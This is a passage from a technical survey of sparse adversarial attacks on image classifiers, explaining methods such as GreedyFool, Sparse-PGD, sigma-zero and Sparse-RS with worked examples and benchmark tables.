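This procedure is slow because every round runs a full optimisation. Removing one pixel at a time from an MNIST digit until 30 remained would take about 750 rounds. The attack can remove several pixels per round, and it saves more time by starting each optimisation from the previous solution. According to *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), the attack first adjusts this solution to fit the smaller set of pixels it can still change.

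In 2016 Carlini and Wagner described their L0 attack as the first published one that could cause targeted errors on ImageNet. It avoids JSMA's search over pairs of pixels, so the computation it needs grows more slowly with image size. They also used it against defensive distillation, which Papernot's group had tested with JSMA. This defence trains a network on another network's output probabilities instead of the original labels. It had reduced the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but all three of Carlini and Wagner's attacks, including the L0 attack, succeeded on every image.

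### GreedyFool: adding pixels, then removing some

*GreedyFool* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2020) first adds pixels until the classifier gets the image wrong, then removes the unnecessary ones.

In each round of the first stage, GreedyFool computes the gradient of the margin at the current, partly altered image. It multiplies the gradient at each pixel by a weight between 0 and 1 that is low where a change would be easy to notice. It then selects the k unselected pixels with the largest products, where k is the number added per round, not the total budget. Next, it changes all the pixels selected so far in proportion to their current gradients, limiting how far each can end up from its original value. Pixels selected in earlier rounds stay selected, but their colours keep changing, whereas JSMA makes a pixel white and leaves it.

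The weights come from a "distortion map", which estimates how visible a change at each pixel would be. A neural network produces the map, and a second network learns to tell original images from ones with random noise added according to the map. The first network learns to place noise where the second can't detect it. GreedyFool gives weight 0 to the 30% of pixels with the highest distortion, weight 1 to the 25% with the lowest, and weights in between to the rest.

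When a pixel's brightness could change by at least half the full range, Dong and colleagues added one pixel per round. For smaller limits, they added one pixel in the first round, two in the second, and so on. This adds 190 pixels in 19 rounds, using 19 gradient computations instead of 190. Pixels added in the same round come from one ranking, so this is a compromise between ranking once and re-ranking after every change.

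GreedyFool's removal stage starts by restoring the pixel that has changed least. It then tries the remaining perturbation at a range of strengths up to the limit. If any of these versions still fools the classifier, the attack leaves the pixel restored and keeps the weakest version that works. Otherwise it marks the pixel as necessary and tests the next one. The search continues after a failed removal, whereas the Carlini-Wagner attack stops. GreedyFool's ranking is cruder than Carlini-Wagner's because it considers only the size of the change and ignores the gradient. This stage needs no new gradients, and the attack can test all the strengths for one pixel in a single batch.

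On 5,000 ImageNet photographs, with no limit on how much a pixel could change, GreedyFool fooled the Inception-v3 classifier every time. It changed a median of 27 pixels, or 0.03% of the image, but a mean of 62, because some images needed far more. With a limit of 10 brightness levels out of 255, the median rose to about 222. On CIFAR-10 without a limit, GreedyFool needed a median of 4 pixels and 0.11 seconds per image, compared with 13 pixels and 1.19 seconds for JSMA, which was too slow for the ImageNet comparison.

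Dong and colleagues also ran the attack with parts left out, using the limit of 10 levels. The figures are numbers of changed pixels.

| Version of the attack | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Adding only | 537 | 188 |
| Adding and removing | 427 | 161 |
| Adding with the distortion map | 607 | 244 |
| Adding with the map, then removing | 552 | 223 |

Without the map, the removal stage eliminated about a fifth of the pixels on average, so later choices in the first stage had clearly made some earlier ones redundant. The map made the changes harder to detect, but the attack had to change more pixels because the map excluded some of the most effective ones.

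Dong and colleagues also tested FGSM-style steps in place of the proportional ones. The mean number of pixels rose from 537 to 1,149, although by the linear argument for FGSM it should have fallen. They suggest that a dense attack can work with an imprecise direction because it adds up tiny effects from about 268,000 values, while theirs had only about 1,600. The result also suggests that the margin is far from linear over changes of this size.

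### LP-BFGS: ranking once, then choosing the values

*LP-BFGS Attack* (Zhang, Qian and colleagues, 2022) ranks the input values once to choose which ones to change, then keeps that set fixed while it searches for the best new values.

The ranking uses *integrated gradients*, a method for explaining which parts of an input led to a network's output. It chooses a baseline image x′, moves in a straight line from the baseline to the real image x, and averages the gradient along the way. The score of input value i is

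(xᵢ − xᵢ′) × (average derivative of the output with respect to value i along the line)

This measures how much each value contributed to the current label, but an attacker wants to know which changes would alter the label. With a black baseline, for example, every value that is zero gets a score of zero, even if increasing it would change the label.

The attack keeps the K input values with the highest scores, counting each colour channel separately. It then minimizes a weighted sum of the perturbation's length and a classification loss using BFGS, a standard optimisation method that estimates the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, from successive gradients. Keeping K small makes this practical, because the matrix takes about 4 megabytes for 1,000 values but would take 144 gigabytes for all the values in a 256 by 256 colour image. The optimisation runs until the gradient is close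 to zero or it reaches its iteration limit.

Zhang and colleagues also tried supports of random values and of the lowest-ranked values. The table gives success rates against a ResNet-34 on ImageNet. The FGSM rows give results for a single step on the same supports, large enough to push each value to 0 or 1.

| Values changed | Method | Top-ranked | Random | Bottom-ranked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | LP-BFGS | 24.5% | 9.1% | 5.4% |
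| 40 | FGSM | 11.6% | 5.2% | 3.1% |
| 400 | LP-BFGS | 89.3% | 63.8% | 39.4% |
| 400 | FGSM | 44.2% | 24.5% | 13.4% |
| 1,000 | LP-BFGS | 97.6% | 94.7% | 69.1% |
| 1,000 | FGSM | 59.0% | 39.3% | 21.9% |

The ranking finds useful values. When LP-BFGS changes 40 values, it succeeds nearly three times as often with the top-ranked ones as with random ones. With 1,000 values, a random choice is almost as good, provided the attacker optimises the values carefully. LP-BFGS on 1,000 random values did much better than a single step on the 1,000 top-ranked ones.

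The curvature information seems to add little. When Zhang and colleagues ran the Carlini-Wagner L2 attack on the same 1,000 top-ranked values, it succeeded on 96.2% of images and took about a quarter of the time.

### When re-ranking picks different pixels

A ranking made once can go wrong when two pixels have overlapping effects. Take a toy image with three black pixels, a, b and c, and suppose the margin of the true class is

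5 − 4a − 3b − 2c + 3ab

The attacker can change two pixels from 0 to 1 (white). At the original image the derivatives are −4, −3 and −2, so an attacker who ranks the pixels only once picks a and b. The margin falls to 5 − 4 − 3 + 3 = 1, and the label stays the same.

An attacker who re-ranks also starts with a. This makes the derivative for b, which is −3 + 3a, equal to zero, while the derivative for c is still −2. The attacker therefore changes c next, the margin falls to −1, and the classifier misclassifies the image. The last term in the formula makes b redundant once a has changed. The original gradient doesn't reflect this because each of its entries measures the effect of changing one pixel alone.

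With small steps, the original ranking picks the better pair. If each chosen pixel can move by only 0.1, changing a and b lowers the margin by 0.67, compared with 0.60 for a and c. The two pairs lower the margin equally at a step of one third, and a and c lower it more at larger steps.

Re-ranking can still miss pixels that affect the margin only when changed together. For example, the image could have two more black pixels, d and e, whose only effect on the margin is −7de. If the margin starts at 6.5, changing a and c leaves it at 0.5, while changing d and e brings it to −0.5. But the derivative for d or e is zero while the other is black, so an attack that adds pixels by gradient never picks either. JSMA's pair search would miss them too, because it adds the two separate derivatives and gets zero.

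Elimination finds d and e in this example. If all five pixels start white, it removes b first because b contributes nothing, then c, then a. The remaining two pixels are enough to change the label. A real attack would also need a starting perturbation that includes such a pair. Other attacks reduce the risk of missing such a pair. Sparse projected gradient descent can revise its whole set of changed pixels as it runs, and GreedyPixel checks a candidate's effect on the model's output before accepting it.

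Little direct evidence shows how much re-ranking helps with real classifiers. Dong and colleagues argue for using the latest gradient in every round, but they did not test a version that kept the first ranking. The closest comparison is between their attack, GreedyFool, and Zhang and colleagues' LP-BFGS. Both attacked a CIFAR-10 network of the same design, called Network in Network. GreedyFool fooled it on 95.8% of images by changing at most 20 pixels, which contain 60 input values. LP-BFGS succeeded on 88.4% with 60 values, even though it could spread them over more than 20 pixels. This favours re-ranking, but the two attacks also use different scores and optimisers, and the networks may not have been identical.

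In other comparisons, re-ranking showed no advantage. On a CIFAR-10 ResNet-20, Zhang and colleagues found that LP-BFGS, limited to 60 values, succeeded on about 90% of images or more, depending on the loss, while JSMA succeeded on 66% with the same limit. JSMA re-ranks after every pair it changes, but it had to reach a randomly chosen target class and could only set values to their maximum. FastJSMA, which apparently ranks once per class it tries, did as well as JSMA at eight changes. To isolate the effect of re-ranking, a study would have to run one attack twice, with the same score, limit and optimiser, and freeze the ranking in one run.

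## Attacks that optimise the whole image and keep only a few pixels

JSMA and GreedyFool pick a few pixels at a time, so an early choice can prevent the attack from finding a better set. Another family of attacks builds on PGD. In each iteration, these attacks compute a change for the whole image or a large part of it, then use a limit, a penalty or a cut-off to leave most pixels unchanged.

If the margin were a linear function of the image, the attacker could take the k pixels that individually lower it most. In a real network, the effects of different pixels interact, and finding the smallest set that changes the label is NP-hard (Cinà, Villani and colleagues, 2024, *σ-zero*; Modas, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2018, *SparseFool*), so no known method solves every case in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the image.

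Attackers avoid this by replacing the discrete choice of pixels with a continuous problem. Some limit or minimise the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes, which tends to favour a few large changes over many small ones. Others still use the L0 count, the number of changed pixels, but use gradients to adjust continuous variables that determine which pixels count as changed.

### The steepest step under an L1 limit

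Suppose the total change may be at most ε, and let G be the largest gradient magnitude in the image. The first-order rise in the loss then satisfies

g₁δ₁ + … + gₙδₙ ≤ |g₁||δ₁| + … + |gₙ||δₙ| ≤ G · (|δ₁| + … + |δₙ|) ≤ G · ε

The rise reaches Gε only if every change has the same sign as its gradient, only values with gradient magnitude G change, and the attacker spends the whole budget. If a single value j has the largest gradient, just one perturbation meets all these conditions:

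δⱼ = ε · sign(gⱼ), and δᵢ = 0 for every other i

A version of PGD that follows this direction changes one input value per iteration, so it needs a forward and a backward pass through the network for each change.

This derivation ignores the limited range of the image's values. For CIFAR-10, researchers often use ε = 12, but no value can move by more than 1. The steepest step that respects both ε and this range has to change several values, in order of gradient. In *Mind the Box*, Croce and Hein (2021) calculated that it changes slightly more than 2ε values on average when the image's values are random, because a random value has on average half the range left to move. At ε = 12, that is about 25 of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image.

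### Sparse L1 descent: a fixed share of the largest gradients

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, wanted an L1 attack fast enough for adversarial training. Their sparse L1 descent attack, or SLIDE, spreads each step over all the values whose gradient magnitude reaches a chosen percentile. With the 99th percentile, for example, it changes the top 1%. If n values qualify, the update is

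δᵢ ← δᵢ + (γ / n) · sign(gᵢ) for the n selected values

so each step adds up to γ however many values share it. SLIDE skips any value that is already at 0 or 1 and whose gradient points further out. If the total change then exceeds ε, the attack projects the perturbation back onto the L1 limit. This projection subtracts the same amount from the magnitude of every change and sets to zero any change smaller than that amount, so it also removes values from the support.

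SLIDE uses the same selection rule that Liang and colleagues applied once to GoogLeNet, but it selects a smaller share and ranks the values again in every iteration. Croce and Hein give SLIDE's default share as 1%, or about 31 values for CIFAR-10, which is close to the 25 in the steepest step. They found that this default worked best on average for CIFAR-10, but the best share differed between classifiers.

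Tramèr and Boneh report that SLIDE outperformed the attack that changes one value at a time and was competitive with a slower optimisation-based attack. They also trained a CIFAR-10 classifier on SLIDE's adversarial examples. That classifier got about 66% of test images right when the total change could reach 7.8, while an ordinary classifier got none right.

### L1-APGD: adapting the share

Croce and Hein's attack, L1-APGD, also changes the values with the largest gradients, but it adjusts how many it changes as it runs. It starts with a fifth of all values, about 614 for CIFAR-10, to explore many possibilities quickly. After every 4% of its iterations, it counts the values changed in the highest-loss image so far and sets the number for the next updates to two thirds of that count. The updates therefore become sparser as that image's perturbation does. By the last iterations, the updates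 changed around 2ε values on average, although the algorithm doesn't enforce this number.

The step size starts at ε. At each check, if the share has fallen by 5% or less since the last check, the attack divides the step by 1.5, down to a minimum of ε/10. If the share has fallen by more than 5%, the attack resets the step to ε and restarts from the best image. The full version also allows a total change of 3ε for the first 30% of iterations and 2ε for the next 30%, and enforces the real limit only in the last 40%.

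L1-APGD also corrects an error in earlier attacks, which projected their perturbations onto the L1 limit and then clipped the image to the range from 0 to 1. This can leave much of the limit unused. For example, a step might raise two values, 0.9 and 0.5, by 0.8 and 0.4 when the total limit is 0.4. The L1 projection subtracts 0.4 from both changes, leaving 0.4 and 0. Clipping then cuts the first change to 0.1, since the value can't exceed 1, so the attack uses only a quarter of the limit. L1-APGD uses the exact projection, which accounts for the L1 limit and the pixel range together and gives changes of 0.1 and 0.3, which use the full 0.4. Sorting the values makes the exact projection about as fast as the ordinary one.

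Croce and Hein compared the attacks on 12 CIFAR-10 classifiers, with ε = 12, 1,000 images and 100 iterations. On 11 of them, robust accuracy was 1.4 to 11.7 points lower under L1-APGD than under SLIDE. The exception was a defence that hides its gradients, where a black-box attack beat both. These figures don't show how much the adaptive share helps, because L1-APGD also differs from SLIDE in its projection, step size and starting phase.

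A fixed share may cause a separate problem in adversarial training. Croce and Hein found that training on standard L1 attacks often produced classifiers that resisted the training attack but not others. They guess that these attacks always produce perturbations of about the same sparsity, so training never covers the rest of the allowed set, but they left a proper test to later work. A network trained with L1-APGD kept about 60% robust accuracy at ε = 12 against a group of strong attacks, compared with 52% for the next best model.

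### SparseFool: treating the boundary as flat

SparseFool, by Modas and colleagues, has no fixed budget and looks for the smallest total change that alters the label. It starts with DeepFool, which finds a nearby point on the boundary between the true class and another class. It then treats the boundary around this point as a flat surface and computes its slope from the gradients there. SparseFool takes the input value with the steepest slope and moves it just far enough to reach the surface. If the value hits 0 or 1 first, the attack leaves it there and moves the value with the next steepest slope. Real boundaries curve, so the label may still be the same at the end, in which case SparseFool finds a new boundary point and repeats. An L1 version of DeepFool that ignored the limits of 0 and 1 fooled a VGG-16 classifier on almost all ImageNet photographs by changing 0.037% of the pixels on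 average, but only 13% of the altered images still fooled it after clipping to valid colours. On MNIST, SparseFool's perturbations were 2.9 times as sparse as JSMA's and it ran 4.7 times as fast. On CIFAR-10, they were 2.4 times as sparse and it ran 15.5 times as fast.

### Why an L1 limit doesn't guarantee few pixels

With values scaled from 0 (black) to 1 (white), a perturbation with an L1 norm of 12 can turn 12 input values of a CIFAR-10 image from black to white, or shift all 3,072 values by almost one brightness level each. To first order, the concentrated change is more effective only to the extent that some gradients are much larger than others.

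Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ₁ Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, tested how much L1 attacks depend on large individual changes. They kept the limit on total change in SLIDE, L1-APGD and a third attack, FMN, and added a cap on the change to any single input value. For each of 18 combinations of attack, classifier and dataset, they looked for the tightest cap at which the attack kept at least 95% of its original success rate. This cap was never above 32/255. At these caps, the attacks kept a median of 97% of their original success rate, while the largest single change fell by a median of 80%.

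In the most extreme case, L1-APGD attacked a CIFAR-100 classifier with a total budget of 4. It succeeded on 97.4% of images without a cap on the change to each value, and on 98.3% with a cap of 2/255. At that cap, an attack must change at least 510 values to use its full budget. The optimiser must have searched the smaller, capped set slightly more successfully, because every perturbation in that set was also allowed without the cap.

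The cap has to apply while the attack is running. When Shirian and colleagues clipped finished perturbations, the success rate fell by up to 88 percentage points more than when they applied the cap during the attack, because the attack could not use the freed budget elsewhere. The caps that worked also varied between attacks and classifiers, and results were less uniform for adversarially trained classifiers. For ordinary classifiers, though, an attack under an L1 limit usually has a much more spread-out alternative that works almost as well, so an attacker who needs to change only a few pixels has to limit their number directly.

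### PGD0: cutting back to k pixels after each step

The most direct way to do this is to take an ordinary PGD step on the whole image and then restore all but k pixels. Croce and Hein, in *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks*, worked out which pixels to keep. Let x be the original image, y the image after the step, and z the same image after clipping to the range from 0 to 1. Each pixel gets the score

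gainᵢ = ‖yᵢ − xᵢ‖² − ‖yᵢ − zᵢ‖²

where each term adds up the squared differences over the pixel's colour channels. The attack, PGD0, keeps the clipped colours of the k pixels with the largest gains and restores the rest. This gives the allowed image closest to y, so the projection is exact even though the allowed set is not convex.

For a pixel that stays in range, the gain is the squared size of its change. If the pixel goes out of range, its gain is less than that. Suppose k = 1 and a grey-scale image has one pixel that moves from 0.5 to 0.9 and another that moves from 0.95 to 1.55. The first has a gain of 0.16. The second moves further, but clipping reduces its change to 0.05 and its gain is only 0.36 − 0.30 = 0.06, so PGD0 keeps the first.

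The projection is exact, but according to Zhong and Liu, PGD0 is very likely to end in a local maximum, where no small change raises the loss. One reason is that PGD0 restores every pixel outside the support to its original value after each step, while pixels inside the support keep the changes they have built up. By the gain formula, a new pixel can therefore replace an old one only if it gains more in a single step than the old one has gained in total.

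### Sparse-PGD: separate variables for where and how much

Zhong and Liu's attack, Sparse-PGD, avoids this by splitting the perturbation into two parts that it updates separately:

δ = p · m

Here p is the *magnitude tensor*, which stores a possible colour change for every pixel. The mask m is 1 for the k pixels that the attack changes and 0 for the others. Multiplying p by m pixel by pixel sets every change outside the mask to zero in the result. A pixel outside the mask can still have a large change stored in p.

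The magnitudes only have to keep the image in range, so the attack can update them with the same signed steps as ordinary PGD. The mask is harder because it contains only zeros and ones. Sparse-PGD therefore gives every pixel a continuous score u and lets the k highest scores determine the mask. With s for the sigmoid function, s(u) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵘ), each iteration makes three updates:

p ← clip(p + α · sign(gₚ))

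u ← u + β · gᵤ / ‖gᵤ‖

m ← 1 for the k pixels with the largest s(u), and 0 for the rest

The constants α and β are step sizes, and ‖gᵤ‖ is the Euclidean length of gᵤ. To get gₚ and gᵤ, the attack first computes g, the derivative of the loss with respect to δ at the current altered image. The gradient for the scores is

gᵤ = g · p · s(u) · (1 − s(u))

added up over a pixel's colour channels. Picking the k highest scores has no useful derivative, so this formula leaves that step out and treats the mask as if it were s(u). The product g · p estimates how much the loss would rise if the attack switched on the pixel's stored change. Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack uses a similar product to decide which pixel to restore, but only for pixels it has already changed.

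There are two versions of the gradient for the magnitudes:

gₚ = g · m (the *sparse* gradient)

gₚ = g · s(u) (the *unprojected* gradient)

The sparse gradient is the true derivative with the mask held fixed. It is zero outside the mask, so only the k selected pixels get new colours. The unprojected gradient updates the stored change of every pixel, including those switched off. Because s(u) is always positive and the update uses only the sign of gₚ, each value moves by the full α in the direction FGSM would choose. Zhong and Liu run the attack with both gradients. They found that the sparse gradient is better at refining a promising set of pixels and the unprojected one is better at exploring new sets.

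The table shows one iteration on a toy grey-scale image with three pixels, k = 1, α = 0.1 and β = 0.5. The mask starts on pixel 1, so the network's input is (0.7, 0.4, 0.6). The values of g are invented.

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original image x | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Stored change p | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0.1 |
| Score u | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Mask m | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient g | 0.5 | −1.5 | 2.0 |
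| Score gradient gᵤ | 0.024 | 0.110 | 0.050 |
| New score | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.20 |
| New mask | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| New p, sparse gradient | 0.3 | −0.3 | 0.1 |
| New p, unprojected gradient | 0.3 | −0.4 | 0.2 |

Pixel 3 has the largest gradient, but the mask moves from pixel 1 to pixel 2 because pixel 2 has a much larger stored change. With the sparse gradient, the step changed p only at pixel 1, which the mask has just dropped, and the new image is (0.5, 0.1, 0.6). With the unprojected gradient, the step also changed pixel 2 while it was switched off, and the new image is (0.5, 0, 0.6). The attack stops if the predicted label is wrong. Otherwise it begins the next iteration from the new values.

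The mask changes only when one pixel's score overtakes another's, so the scores can change for many iterations without affecting the image. If the mask stays the same for three iterations in a row and the model still classifies the image correctly, Sparse-PGD resets all the scores to random values. It keeps the stored colour changes, so with the unprojected gradient the newly selected pixels start with useful colours. Zhong and Liu report that Sparse-PGD is the strongest white-box attack at a given pixel budget.

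### Sigma-zero: a smooth count

Sparse-PGD needs a value for k before it starts. The sigma-zero attack of Cinà and colleagues instead looks for the smallest number of changes that will fool the classifier on each image. It replaces the L0 norm with a smooth approximation:

count(δ) = sum over i of δᵢ² / (δᵢ² + σ), with σ = 0.001

A change of 0.3 counts as 0.99, a change of 0.03 as 0.47 and a change of 0.003 as 0.01. The approximation gets closer to the true count as σ shrinks. Its derivative pulls a change of 0.03 towards zero more than 200 times as strongly as a change of 0.3, whereas the L1 norm would pull both equally. Gradient descent on the approximation therefore tends to remove small changes and leave large ones alone.

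The attack minimizes

max(margin, 0) + (1 if the label is still correct, otherwise 0) + count(δ) / d

where d is the number of input values. The second term has no derivative and only ensures that any successful perturbation scores better than any unsuccessful one. Once the label is wrong, the first term is zero and gradient descent only reduces the count. If that makes the label correct again, the margin returns to the objective and pushes the image back across the boundary. The attack can switch between these aims without a weight to balance them, whereas the Carlini-Wagner attack has to search for one.

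The smooth count leaves many tiny changes that are not exactly zero, and each would add 1 to the true L0 norm. After every step, sigma-zero therefore sets all changes below a threshold to zero. The threshold starts at 0.3, rises slightly when the current image fools the classifier, and falls when it doesn't.

The first iteration essentially ranks values by gradient. The attack starts with an unchanged image, where the smooth count has zero derivative, and scales the gradient so that its largest entry is 1. The initial step size is 1, so each value changes by its scaled gradient unless it reaches 0 or 1 first. The threshold then undoes the change to every value whose gradient is less than 30% of the largest. Later iterations can change those values again, and the step size falls gradually to zero. The attack returns the successful perturbation with the fewest changed values.

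Cinà and colleagues compared sigma-zero with 11 other sparse attacks on 18 classifiers, using the full test sets of MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 1,000 ImageNet images. They allowed 1,000 iterations and used the same settings for every classifier. They report that sigma-zero succeeded more often, changed fewer values and ran faster than the other attacks, and that it always succeeded when the budget was large enough. They counted changed input values, so their results aren't directly comparable with Sparse-PGD's pixel budgets.

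### Keeping the changed pixels together

An L0 limit doesn't restrict where the changed pixels are, and sparse attacks often scatter them over the image. Some researchers want the changes to form connected regions instead, because a region is easier to compare with parts of the object in the image.

*GSE* (Sadiku, Wagner and Pokutta, 2025) first chooses the regions to change and then the colours. In the first phase, the attack minimizes the classification loss plus a penalty on the square root of each change's magnitude. A single change of 1 adds 1 to this penalty, while a hundred changes of 0.01 add 10, although both have the same L1 norm. After each step, the attack blurs a map of the pixels it has changed and uses it to lower the penalty for pixels near a changed one. It can also raise the penalty for pixels farther away, so the changed areas grow outwards. The second phase changes only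 the pixels whose penalty has fallen below its starting value. It minimizes the loss plus the Euclidean length of the perturbation, which makes the changes weaker and less visible.

Sadiku and colleagues ran untargeted attacks on 10,000 images from each dataset. The table compares average results for GSE and StrAttack, an earlier attack that also groups its changes. Both attacks succeeded on every image.

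| Classifier | GSE: pixels changed | GSE: separate regions | StrAttack: pixels changed | StrAttack: separate regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 42 | 1.7 | 118 | 7.5 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 1,629 | 8.4 | 7,265 | 15.3 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 941 | 5.1 | 3,589 | 10.8 |

The comparison probably favours GSE, because Sadiku and colleagues tuned its settings to minimise the number of pixels and regions but ran StrAttack with its recommended settings. Grouping pixels also means changing more of them. GreedyFool fooled a different ImageNet classifier with a median of 27 pixels, far below GSE's averages. In targeted attacks on the ResNet-50, GSE changed 12,014 pixels on average, nearly a quarter of a 224 by 224 image.

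GSE also scored higher than the other attacks on interpretability, measured as the share of the perturbation's Euclidean length that falls on pixels important to the classifier. The importance map comes from the JSMA group's work on adversarial saliency. A high score therefore shows that the attack changes pixels the classifier is sensitive to, but not that people would find those pixels meaningful.

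*A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks*, by Heshmati, Soleimani Roudi and colleagues (2025), uses one formula for single values, whole pixels and regions. Their attack, ATOS, divides the input into groups and adds up

1 − exp(−(sum of squared changes in the group) / 2σ²)

over all of them. With a small σ, a group adds almost nothing if none of its values has changed and almost 1 if any value has changed noticeably. If each group is a single input value, the sum approximates the ordinary L0 norm. If each group contains the three channels of one pixel, it counts pixels.

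ATOS selects regions by using overlapping windows of neighbouring pixels. In a row of pixels with a window of three starting at every position, each pixel belongs to three windows. Two changed pixels far apart affect six windows, but two adjacent ones affect only four, so the penalty is lower when changes are close together. Another penalty, a smooth version of the L-infinity norm, discourages large individual changes without setting a fixed limit. Its gradient falls almost entirely on the largest changes.

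Heshmati and colleagues report a 100% success rate on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and GSE also has a perfect success rate. Both attacks penalize the number of changed pixels but don't cap it. For such attacks, the number of changed pixels is a better measure of strength than the success rate.

### Obscuring and leading noise

Lin, Lou and colleagues wanted perturbations small enough for a person to examine pixel by pixel (*Towards Interpretable Adversarial Examples via Sparse Adversarial Attack*, 2025). Their attack starts with a dense perturbation from iterative FGSM, then reduces the number of changed values while keeping the image adversarial. They expected this to work because the dense attack changes far more values than it needs to. They also hoped that starting from a dense perturbation would help the result fool other networks, since different networks tend to learn similar decision boundaries.

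The paper illustrates its method with a photograph of a panda. The dense attack changed 150,523 of the 150,528 input values. The paper's sparse attack changed 4, which lie in at most four pixels, and took 3.9 seconds. The perturbation was computed on a VGG-16 network, but the related VGG-19 also labelled the altered image "mink", with 97.9% confidence. A competing sparse attack changed 425 values and took 36.9 seconds, and its image did not fool VGG-19. These figures come from one photograph, so they do not show how often the attack does this well.

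Lin and colleagues use their sparsest examples to distinguish two kinds of perturbation. *Obscuring noise* keeps the classifier from recognizing the true class, while *leading noise* pushes it towards the wrong one. JSMA's saliency score already reflects a similar distinction, because it is higher for pixels that raise the target class's score and lower the others'. In Papernot and colleagues' example of a pixel pair, brightening the first pixel is almost purely leading, while brightening the second works by lowering the other classes' scores. A single pixel can also do both. To classify a pixel in a finished perturbation, one could restore its original colour and measure how much the true class's score rises and the wrong class's score falls.

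## Whether the largest gradients mark the right pixels

The successes described so far, starting with GoogLeNet, show that changing the highest-gradient pixels often works, but not that these pixels are the best choice for a given budget. They would be the best choice if the margin were a linear function of the image. In a real network, one can check whether they are by running a search that ignores gradients, or by changing pixels one at a time and measuring the margin after each change.

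### Sparse-RS: searching without gradients

*Sparse-RS* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) describes a black-box attack that uses only the classifier's scores. It first picks k random pixels and sets each of their colour channels randomly to 0 or 1. At each step, it restores a few of these pixels, gives the same number of new ones random extreme colours, and runs the classifier. It keeps the new set only if the margin has fallen. With k = 50 and a limit of 10,000 queries, it swaps eight pixels per step at first and one per step after 4,000 queries.

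Croce and colleagues compared this with JSMA-CE, a simplified JSMA that follows the gradient ranking almost exactly. At each step, JSMA-CE finds the pixel whose loss gradient has the largest total magnitude across its channels, sets each of that pixel's channels to 0 or 1 according to the gradient's sign, and recomputes the gradient. The table gives robust accuracy on 500 ImageNet images with k = 50.

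| Attack | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| JSMA-CE, true gradients | 57.4% | 60.4% |
| JSMA-CE, estimated gradients | 50.4% | 55.2% |
| PGD0, true gradients | 13.0% | 18.8% |
| Sparse-RS, no gradients | 1.8% | 4.2% |

JSMA-CE failed on about three quarters of the images that the classifiers had labelled correctly. Part of the gap between it and Sparse-RS comes from extra computation, because JSMA-CE stops after 50 pixels while Sparse-RS can test 10,000 sets of pixels. But Sparse-RS was ahead even with equal computation. If a backward pass takes as much computation as two forward passes, 50 rounds of JSMA-CE take as much as 150 Sparse-RS queries. Sparse-RS needed a median of 88 queries on VGG-16 and 150 on ResNet-50, so it had fooled at least half the images within 150 queries.

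JSMA-CE unexpectedly worked better with estimated gradients than with true ones. The black-box version keeps refining an estimate of the gradient at the original image, and after every ten queries it tries changing the 50 pixels that currently rank highest. It probably does better because it tries many sets of pixels, while the white-box version tries only one.

Random search can do well because it doesn't have to find the best pixels. Croce and colleagues analysed a linear classifier with d inputs that are each 0 or 1. Call the m most useful inputs "good", and suppose that i of the k inputs in the current set are good. A random swap adds to their number if it removes one of the k − i others and brings in one of the m − i good inputs outside the set. The probability of this is (k − i)/k · (m − i)/(d − k). Adding up the expected waiting times gives

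expected queries = k(d − k) · sum over i from 0 to k − 1 of 1 / ((k − i)(m − i))

For 50,176 black or white pixels and k = 50, this formula gives about 4.1 million queries to find the best 50 pixels, but only about 2,300 to find any 50 from the best tenth. An attacker who knows the gradient of a linear classifier can pick the best 50 immediately, but this helps little if thousands of other sets of pixels also change the label.

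### How wrong the prediction for one pixel can be

For a network that isn't linear, even the true gradient may give the wrong order. The error bound mentioned earlier, from *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss*, comes from a short argument about a single pixel. Let v be the change to a pixel with C channels, g the gradient of the margin at that pixel, and λ a constant such that moving the pixel by some distance changes its gradient by at most λ times that distance. After a fraction t of the change, the gradient differs from g by at most λt‖v‖. Over the whole change, the error therefore adds up to at most λ‖v‖²/2. No channel can move by more than 1, so ‖v‖² is at most C, and

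|true change in the margin − g·v| ≤ λC/2

Changing a new pixel is guaranteed to lower the margin only if the decrease predicted by the gradient is larger than λC/2. The gradient is guaranteed to rank two pixels correctly only if their predicted decreases differ by more than the sum of their error bounds.

Suppose a grey-scale image has two black pixels, a and b. Brightening a by v changes the margin by −0.8v + v², and brightening b by v changes it by −0.3v. The gradients are −0.8 and −0.3, so a ranks first. With a step of 0.1 the ranking is right, because brightening a lowers the margin by 0.07 and brightening b lowers it by 0.03. With a step of 1 the ranking is wrong, because brightening a raises the margin by 0.2 while brightening b lowers it by 0.3. Here λ is 2 and C is 1, so the bound is 1, which equals the error for a, whose predicted change was −0.8 and actual change was 0.2.

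The paper doesn't estimate λ for real networks, and many networks are only piecewise smooth. The bound therefore shows how the ranking can fail, but not how often it does.

### Measuring the ranking

To find out, *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* compares predicted with true effects on 12 CIFAR-10 and 5 ImageNet classifiers. For an unchanged pixel, the *add score* is the largest decrease in the margin that the gradient predicts:

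add score = sum over channels of max(−g(1 − x), g·x)

A channel with value x can rise by at most 1 − x or fall by at most x, so a channel already at its limit adds nothing if the gradient points past that limit. The *drop score* of a changed pixel is −g·v, the amount the attacker is predicted to lose by restoring the pixel.

For each classifier, the experiment took 64 images that a search had not yet broken and paused the search just before its 1,000th step. It then added each unchanged pixel and removed each changed pixel, one at a time, and recorded the true margin each time. The table gives Spearman correlations, which compare two rankings, where 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation and −1 means the reverse order. The two robust ResNet-50s had different adversarial training.

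| Classifier | Add score and true gain | Drop score and true loss | Kurtosis of add scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, standard ResNet-50 | −0.17 | 0.43 | 55 |
| ImageNet, robust ResNet-18 | 0.07 | 0.64 | 410 |
| ImageNet, robust ResNet-50 (A) | 0.06 | 0.65 | 303 |
| ImageNet, robust ResNet-50 (B) | 0.12 | 0.64 | 250 |
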